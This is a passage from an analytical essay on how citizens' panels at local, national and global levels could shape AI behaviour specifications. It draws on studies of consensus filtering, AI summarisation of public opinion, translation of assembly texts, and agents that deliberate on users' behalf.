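| Show the full price before payment | 95% | 92% | 90% | Kept |
| Give card details only to the seller | 96% | 94% | 93% | Kept |
| Ask before every payment | 85% | 40% | 55% | Dropped |
| Pay without asking, within a limit the user has set | 30% | 80% | 62% | Dropped |
| Let users waive approval completely | 20% | 65% | 45% | Dropped |

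The agent would probably have followed the two surviving rules anyway, since any respectable travel site does. It now has no rule about when to ask, so it will do whatever its maker prefers. About 57% of all participants supported a spending limit, so a simple majority vote would have kept that rule. A real objection is that the vote would also have imposed the rule on group A, where only 30% wanted it. But dropping the rule doesn't protect group A, because the maker's default may be worse for them than a limit they could set themselves.

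Widely supported rules can still be useful. Anthropic's principle on disability, for example, came from an exercise that looked for support in both groups of voters. Organisers can also rewrite a contested rule. The results of Meta's 2023 forum suggest this can work, because adding a condition often turned a split between countries into agreement. But rewriting takes another round of work, which a filter on a fixed list of statements doesn't include.

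Looking for agreement can also make the wording vaguer. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents give opinions on their users' behalf, propose joint statements and rank them. The researchers compared the site's winning statements with those from nine other methods across ten deliberations. Two AI judges rated how well each statement represented the participants and, on a scale from 1 to 5, how ready it was to put into practice.

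The site's own method represented participants best, but its statements averaged 2.2 for readiness from one judge and 1.5 from the other. A score of 2 means a statement gives a direction but no specifics. When the researchers instead told a model to read all the opinions and be specific, readiness rose to 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that naming an actor, a mechanism or a deadline reduces support.

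Their two judges disagreed about how much the specific statements lose. Each judge compared these statements with a plain AI summary of the same opinions. One found a severe loss, with the specific statements representing participants better in only 26% of clear verdicts. The other found a slight loss, putting the figure at 87%, compared with 93% for the site's own method. The study did not ask the users themselves which represented them better.

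### What summaries leave out

A company with thousands of comments will probably have a language model summarise them before anyone drafts a rule. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on this task with written opinions from people in the United States. To see how minority views fared, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked each person whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. A separate model, which the researchers had trained on people's ratings of summaries, then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

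All the models represented self-described minorities less well than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. In the study's main test, the 18 models' overall scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62, so on tariffs, holding a minority view could matter as much as the choice between the best model and the worst. The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, and most models represented these less well too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When they picked people at random instead, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

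The two methods mostly picked different people. Many who felt they were in a minority had written something quite common, often with phrases such as "I'm not sure". People with rare ideas, such as using AI to help ferment kombucha, often didn't see themselves as unusual. Some of the first gap may therefore come from hesitant writing rather than unpopular views. The scoring model is also imperfect. Its scores correlate with people's own ratings at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. The summarising models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

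A rule can miss a needed exception when a summary leaves out unusual views, because exceptions often start as one person's experience. Suppose a member with arthritis tells the panel that tapping through every extra confirmation screen hurts her hands. A summary that "members wanted control over payments" would be accurate, but a drafter who read only that would have no reason to write an exception for her.

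Summaries written by people can change a rule too. *AI, good servant, bad master*, the EPFL AI Center's article about the Swiss assembly, says the members' central message is that AI shouldn't decide autonomously in ways that weaken individual choice or create dependency. The preamble doesn't limit the rule to decisions with those effects. An agent that picks a window seat without asking decides for the user, but it hardly weakens her choice or makes her dependent. A drafter working from the article could allow this, while one working from the preamble might not.

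### A word that changed in translation

The members deliberated in French, and EPFL AI Center's *Assemblée citoyenne sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) has the original wording. It uses "une relation de maîtrise" where the English version has a "relationship of control". *Maîtrise* can mean control, but it also means skilled command of something, such as a language or a tool. The German version, EPFL AI Center's *Bürger:innenversammlung zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026), uses *Kontrolle*, which also loses the sense of skill.

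A drafter who reads "control" will think of a confirmation button. One who reads *maîtrise*, particularly as the opposite of dependence, might require the agent to explain why it chose a fare, so that the user could book the next trip without it. A confirmation button would not teach her how to do that, and an agent that explained everything could still pay without asking her.

The slogan also changed in translation. The French calls AI a "bonne esclave", a good slave, while the English version uses "servant" and the German *Dienerin*, a female servant. Unlike a slave, a servant has the right to refuse an order, such as one to send money to an obvious fraudster. It would be unwise to draft a rule from a slogan, and the translators may only have wanted to avoid an offensive word, but a reader of the English text would not know that they had a choice of words.

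Careful legal translation has similar problems. The EU's AI Act, which had professional translators and legal reviewers, is binding in 24 languages. *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments*, a correction notice for the Act from the Council of the EU, lists nine language versions with "obvious errors", including the French, German and Spanish. Other Council notices cover the Dutch and Slovenian versions and, in March 2026, the Czech. Together, the notices cover 11 languages.

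### Which losses grow with the area

A drafter has to add details to a panel's recommendation at every geographic level. If a village panel had written the Swiss preamble, a drafter would still have to decide which payments count and who can waive approval. A local panel might leave fewer gaps if it discussed a single service, such as the council's own booking system, but a national panel could discuss a single service too.

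The loss from requiring agreement grows with the number of groups that have to agree. If each group has an 80% chance of supporting a rule, independently of the others, the rule's chance of surviving is:

- with two groups, 0.8² = 64%
- with four groups, 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%
- with 27 groups, such as the EU's member states, 0.8²⁷ ≈ 0.2%

The actual loss would be smaller because real populations aren't independent, and majorities in all four countries in Meta's 2023 forum agreed on many rules. A town would also lose contested rules this way if it required agreement between drivers and cyclists, or between tenants and landlords.

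How much a summary loses depends more on the number of contributions than on the size of the area they come from. In the 2025 tests, the quality of summaries stopped improving beyond about 100 opinions. In an assembly of 40, two people with an unusual view can read the draft and object if it leaves their view out. In an online exercise with 10,000 participants, the same share would be 500 people, and they may never see the summary. Transnational exercises are often large and online, so they face a greater risk of this, but a city could hold an exercise just as large.

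Translation problems arise whenever the panel and the drafter use different languages. OpenAI and Anthropic write their specifications in English, so even a panel from one French-speaking village would need a translator. A transnational panel also needs translation between its members, and each language adds another version that somebody has to check.

### Giving the rule back to people

The simplest remedy is to show the panel the finished rule and ask for a vote. Liverpool's organisers held an online session with members after editing the principles, but OpenAI never showed its 2025 participants the final edits. In about an hour, the Swiss members could have compared the booking rule with the version that leaves every payment to the user. Their vote would settle the drafter's main choices, but not the many smaller ones that arise each time a company revises its text.

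Low and colleagues also suggest choosing the most widely supported statement first and then rewriting it to be more specific, but they haven't tested this. The rewrite might lose the original's support, so participants would have to rate it again.

AI summaries can also cover more views than the texts people write now. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used AI agents to represent Swiss lawmakers from six parties on 12 national votes. The agents discussed each vote and wrote short statements meant to bridge their differences. These statements generally covered more of the range of opinion among a party's agents than the party's press release did, although the benefit varied between parties. A press release is easy to outperform on this measure because a party writes one to look united. The researchers also measured the range of opinion among the agents, not among the lawmakers.

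When a contested rule goes against some people's preferences, understanding other people's views and experiences may help them accept it. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 181 people on policies about work, such as raising the minimum wage. Some participants could explore a display of other people's positions and listen to recordings of their experiences. Compared with the other participants, they trusted the process more, understood others better and thought the decisions more legitimate, even though everyone saw decisions that went against their own preferences. They weren't consistently more willing to engage with people who disagreed with them. The display also keeps the kind of personal detail that a summary tends to drop, such as the arthritis in the earlier example.

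Another proposal is to have AI speak for people who are absent from a deliberation. *The Empty Chair* (2025) tested such a tool with students. One student found its questions too general and partly a repeat of the group's own. Another warned that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". AI-written comments on proposed US regulations in *DOCKET* (2026) support that warning. Only 0.8% of their claims drew on experience, and about 60% concerned procedure, compared with 16% in people's own comments.

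### Agents that deliberate for individuals

An agent that first interviews the person it represents has more information to use. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested such agents with 746 people in the United States in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. Each participant tried three methods of dividing a budget between four priorities in AI safety. On privacy, for example, the priorities included consent for the use of personal data and limits on government surveillance. In the first method, participants joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. In the second, an agent interviewed them and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget.

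Participants rated the direct discussion at 7.6 out of ten, the agents at 6.9 and the single AI at 6.1. The researchers report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches a satisfaction questionnaire, but on the ten-point rating the agents closed 0.8 of the 1.5 points, or just over half. The remaining gap in fairness between the agents and direct discussion was small enough to be due to chance.

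Most participants still preferred to speak for themselves. They also changed their budgets slightly more when they did, by an average of 15.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. But the direct discussion included no other people, so the study can't show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly. When the researchers asked participants to imagine a discussion with other people, they were evenly split between that and the agents.

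The agents also introduced a new kind of inequality. In nearly 6,000 simulated deliberations, people had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on the model Claude Opus 5. Someone who knew this could exploit it, and 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about that kind of manipulation.

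An earlier stage of the project is more relevant to written rules. Anthis and colleagues first had agents draft prose policies for governing large groups of AI agents. In 1,000 simulated deliberations, the agents agreed at the earliest possible point, and the simulated people they represented were easily satisfied. The researchers switched to budgets because giving more money to one priority leaves less for another, which exposes disagreement. A behaviour specification is also prose, so agents deliberating on one may agree too quickly unless they have to choose between competing rules, such as the two versions of the booking rule.

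People can't be relied on to correct their agents afterwards either. On the website Low and colleagues studied, only 8 of 91 users revised an opinion their agent had submitted. Agents also wrote more similar opinions when they relied on general knowledge of their users than when they wrote after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. An interview on each topic would help, but it would take up some of the time the agent is supposed to save.

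The Swiss members might object to having an agent argue and compromise for them, because it would be making decisions in their place. They deliberated without using AI and stressed this in their preamble.

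## Which level should decide which rules?

No single level has the best claim to write a whole behaviour specification. A rule against helping people make biological weapons protects everyone in the world, while the rules for a council's housing chatbot mostly affect that council's tenants. Most arguments for local, national or global panels are about AI policy in general, so they fit some parts of a specification much better than others.

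### The case for starting locally

Verhulst and Chwalisz give four reasons for funding local and regional assemblies instead of one global assembly. Local people know how an AI system will affect their own schools and hospitals. They are more likely to trust a process they can see and influence. Their involvement can earn a system a "social license", meaning the community's informal consent to its use. A local assembly can also reconsider a system as it develops, with the people who run the system present.

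The argument works well for something like a chatbot that takes housing repair reports. Unlike a global panel, tenants know which estates lose their heating every winter. They can tell the council that a report from an elderly tenant with no heating shouldn't join the ordinary queue, and the council can change the chatbot's instructions that week.

To illustrate local knowledge, Verhulst and Chwalisz point out that people in one country may see AI in healthcare differently from people in another, which is a better argument for national panels. They also assert a link between proximity and trust but don't measure it. But local bodies clearly act on AI, since a database from the GovLab, the research centre Verhulst co-founded, has 153 examples.

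But a council has authority only over the services it runs. A tenant who asks ChatGPT about her heating gets the defaults OpenAI chose, whatever the council's panel recommended. OpenAI could in principle let each town set the defaults for people inside its boundary, but a commuter would then get different advice at home and at work. Verhulst and Chwalisz might accept much of this, because they want a "multi-layered" system with both local and global parts. They disagree with supporters of a global assembly mainly about what to fund first.

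### Governments can legislate, but may not

A national government can pass a law and fine a company that breaks it, as Taiwan did with fraudulent advertisements, but no council or UN forum can do that to OpenAI.

Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes giving a national panel in the United States a direct say over behaviour specifications. After a three-month briefing on AI, 100 people from across the country would serve on a council for two years. They would select three constitutions for AI models from a pool that includes texts by the leading AI companies, rather than write their own.

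Choosing between finished texts suits a panel of ordinary people, who can judge a detailed rule more easily than they can draft one. But the council would depend heavily on whoever prepared its choices. Experts in government and industry would compile the briefing. If every constitution in the pool let models build profiles of their users, members could not vote for one that didn't.

A bigger problem is that a government with the power to legislate may prefer not to. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, points out that American policy rests on what officials decide to permit and on a voluntary accord that the heads of the leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Yet in polls Austin cites, 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 86% favoured independent safety standards even if these slow development. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google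 are setting up their own standards body, modelled on the one American stockbrokers run for themselves. A federal agency oversees the brokers' body, but no agency would oversee the AI companies' body.

People in many countries also slightly prefer international regulation to national regulation. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war. The proposals varied independently in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether regulation was national or international. This let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

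People were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal for international regulation than one for national regulation (roughly 51.5% versus 48.5%). This preference was stronger for military AI than for AI in the workplace or policing. Safety mattered most to people, who were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first.

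Respondents in five of the seven countries preferred international regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and American respondents had no clear preference. Overall, a small majority favored international regulation, but support was weaker in China and the United States, and an international agreement on AI would achieve little without them.

The survey of French-speaking Switzerland before its assembly seems to support the opposite conclusion, since respondents most often chose the Swiss government to have the main responsibility. But only 31% chose it, and people can want countries to agree on rules while still expecting their own government to enforce them. Neither survey included a question about who should write the rules for a chatbot's answers, and the seven-country study had no local option.

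### An assembly for the whole world

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had said earlier that month that companies should pace the development of the most powerful models. But a company that slows down fears losing to its rivals, and the United States and China fear losing to each other.

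Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, a situation in which everybody does best by cooperating but cooperates only if they trust the others to do the same. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each country, racing is worth 4 whatever the other country does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If a country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is the better choice when:

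10*p* > 4, or *p* > 40%

A country that put the chance at 30% would race, but it would slow down voluntarily if its estimate rose to 60%. Raising the estimate takes inspections and a witness whom all sides believe. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators who work for the companies, and who use the companies' own definitions of risk, can't reassure a rival government.

The argument fails if a government thinks that racing while its rival slows down would be worth, for example, 12, because a temporary lead would be decisive. Racing would then be the better choice even if the government were certain its rival would slow down, and no witness could change that. An assembly of ordinary people would also need technical inspectors to tell it what was happening inside a laboratory.

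How fast AI is developed is a separate question from how a model should answer. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* comes closer to the second question with its plan for a "global constitution for AI". AI companies would first use their own models to survey hundreds of millions of users about what AI should do and never do, and to produce a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies would send their results to a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

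The first stage depends on the companies, but the assembly in the later essay would be independent of them. Landemore wants the UN to convene the final assembly so that the companies don't end up owning the process. She accepts that users of AI don't represent humanity, but argues that early constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this. Such corrections can take a long time. Switzerland adopted its federal constitution in 1848 and gave women the vote in federal elections in 1971.

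No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but campaigners can still use to hold them to account. Countries that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of computer chips. The lack of a court matters less for a behaviour specification, because a company can adopt the text on its own, though it can also drop it later.

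The objections about cost and vagueness are harder to answer. An EU panel costs about as much as 30 small local assemblies, and the Global Assembly on climate produced a very general text. A narrower question would help with vagueness. A global panel could probably give a more precise answer on when a model must refuse to help with a virus than on what AI is for.

### Linking local meetings to global ones

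Other campaigners want to combine the levels. The table lists the five designs for global deliberation from Connected by Data's options report. The examples and the judgments of how each design would work for writing a model's rules were added for this comparison.

| Design | Closest example | Main difficulty for writing a model's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens review an AI summit or scientific report | England's People's Panel, 2023 | The summit may not discuss how models answer |
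| Independent global assembly | Global Assembly on climate, 2021 | No company or government has to respond |
| Separate dialogues around the world | *We, the Internet* | Organisers can't easily combine the local additions |
| Online process that uses technology to gather many views | Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues | Participants may never discuss the rules together |
| AI as one topic in another deliberation | EU panel on democratic resilience, 2026 | AI gets only part of the time |

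The Citizens' Track on AI campaign would use several of these together, with docking points connecting community assemblies to global institutions. According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026), the campaign's case book covers more than 80 exercises on AI with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. People are already talking about AI, so the campaigners need somebody to receive the results.

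Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describes a 2025 project for Britain's Department for Education. Teachers used a toolkit to run discussions in their own classrooms, and more than 1,000 students gave their views on generative AI over six weeks. The students stressed the importance of their relationships with teachers. Davies says the project led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools.

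The department could change those standards because it owned them. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the campaigners want a docking point, has no such power over a company's specification. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first meeting in July 2026, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* describes the result as a summary of discussions and emerging areas of agreement. A docking point there could get a community assembly's views into the next summary, but OpenAI could ignore that summary.

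Davies also proposes dividing decisions between levels by the principle of subsidiarity. Affected communities would decide at the lowest possible level, as long as they respect universal human rights and different systems of governance can work together. Global institutions would set a "governance floor" of actions that only they can take, and groups of countries could go further. But people disagree about which level is the lowest possible. For a behaviour specification, it helps to ask who bears the consequences of each rule.

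### Dividing up a specification

The table shows one way the rules could be divided among the levels. This division is the author's own, and no company uses it. It follows OpenAI's distinction between hard rules, defaults, and instructions from developers and users.

| Part of the specification | Best claim to decide | If levels disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on dangerous help | Global panel | A country may be stricter, but not more lenient |
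| Information a model must not withhold | Global panel | A national law may force an omission, which the company discloses |
| Limits that depend on age or national law | National panel and legislature | Global minimum protections still apply |
| Defaults on facts and balance | Global panel | A local majority can't change the substance of an answer |
| Defaults on manner and personalisation | Panels for different countries or communities write them, and users choose | The user's explicit choice wins |
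| Settings for one public service | The body that runs it, advised by a local panel | National law wins |
| Settings for one person's own assistant | The user | No panel decides, within the limits above |

OpenAI's hard rules, which users and developers can't override, mostly forbid things. A global body has the best claim to set limits on catastrophic harm because that harm crosses borders. If a model gave users in one country instructions for growing a dangerous virus, people everywhere would be at risk, and someone abroad could get the instructions by connecting through that country.

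A country could safely add further refusals to that limit, but stricter rules aren't always safer. Information about how much paracetamol is dangerous can help someone harm themselves, but it can also help a parent whose child has just swallowed some. The global floor therefore needs two kinds of rule, one for what a model must refuse and one for what it must not withhold. A government that requires more refusals may block information that the global floor says a model must provide. OpenAI already promises ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information.

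National bodies have a better claim to set a rule when its limit depends on a country's own laws. OpenAI, for instance, adds safeguards for users under 18, but countries differ on the age when teenagers can consent to medical treatment. A global panel could require models to protect children and let each country set the age.

Assemblies at any level are too slow to handle an emergency. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies set limits in advance within which officials can act quickly, and that they afterwards review whether institutions acted legitimately. A panel could do the same for a company, for example by deciding in advance when the company may suspend a model's internet access.

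In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that no single default would satisfy everyone and suggested that it could eventually have several sets of defaults, each for a different perspective or value system.

Meta's 2023 forum gives an idea of the benefit. In Brazil, 65.0% wanted chatbots to use people's online activity to personalise answers, compared with 32.1% in Germany. Suppose that everyone else wants personalisation off and that the two countries count equally. The share of people who get the default they want is then:

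- with personalisation on in both countries, (65.0 + 32.1) / 2 ≈ 49%
- with it off in both, (35.0 + 67.9) / 2 ≈ 51%
- with it on in Brazil and off in Germany, (65.0 + 67.9) / 2 ≈ 66%

National defaults would suit many more people, but a third would still get a default they didn't want. This matters little if they can change the setting, but if they can't, the company has given each country's majority power over everyone else there.

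Personalisation is also an easy case. A teenager might ask a chatbot whether being gay is an illness, in a country where most people think it is. A default that followed local opinion would give a false answer to someone who may have nobody else to ask. Under OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), localisation in the company's own consumer products may change the language or tone of an answer, but not the substance or balance of the facts.

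The exception for legal compliance makes censorship possible. OpenAI promises that if a law makes it leave something out of an answer, it will tell the user what type of information is missing and why. Someone who asks about a banned protest would at least learn that the answer was incomplete. But a government could ban the notice too, and OpenAI would then have to break the law, break its promise or withdraw the product. A global panel could tell the company in advance which of these to choose, though it couldn't protect the company's local staff from the consequences.

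Sets of defaults don't have to depend on where users live. A user in Delhi could pick the same set as a user in Chicago, which would suit the participants in Meta's 2025 forum who wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing from location. Somebody would still have to decide which sets to offer and which one to give people who never choose.

Dividing the world into regions for this purpose would be hard anyway. Landemore wants the results of a global consultation broken down by region, and contrasts a Western emphasis on privacy with a greater focus on development in Africa and India. But Brazil and Germany show how much countries can differ on privacy, and a single African default could hide similar differences. She also cites an Economist investigation which found that AI models' apparent values are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries.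 If one of those models wrote the regional summaries, it might make the regions look more alike than they are.

A local panel's claim to decide the rules is strongest for a chatbot's settings, because the council or hospital that runs the chatbot can give the model its own instructions. OpenAI is testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum. A national panel could reasonably say what such a tool should teach, while a panel of parents and pupils could decide whether their school's version may write a first draft of an essay.

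Some conflicts between levels will be impossible to resolve by changing an AI system's settings. The Liverpool charter's explanation of privacy says residents should always be able to refuse to have AI used on them. If a national rule required every hospital to send patients to a triage chatbot first, Liverpool's hospitals couldn't restore that choice by rewording the chatbot's instructions. They would need the government to allow an exception, and staff to take calls from patients who refused the chatbot.

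Subsidiarity also limits what a town should decide, because the lowest possible level for many settings is one person. If a resident wants blunt answers from the assistant on her own phone, her neighbours have no good claim to vote on that, even if they would all prefer a politer assistant.
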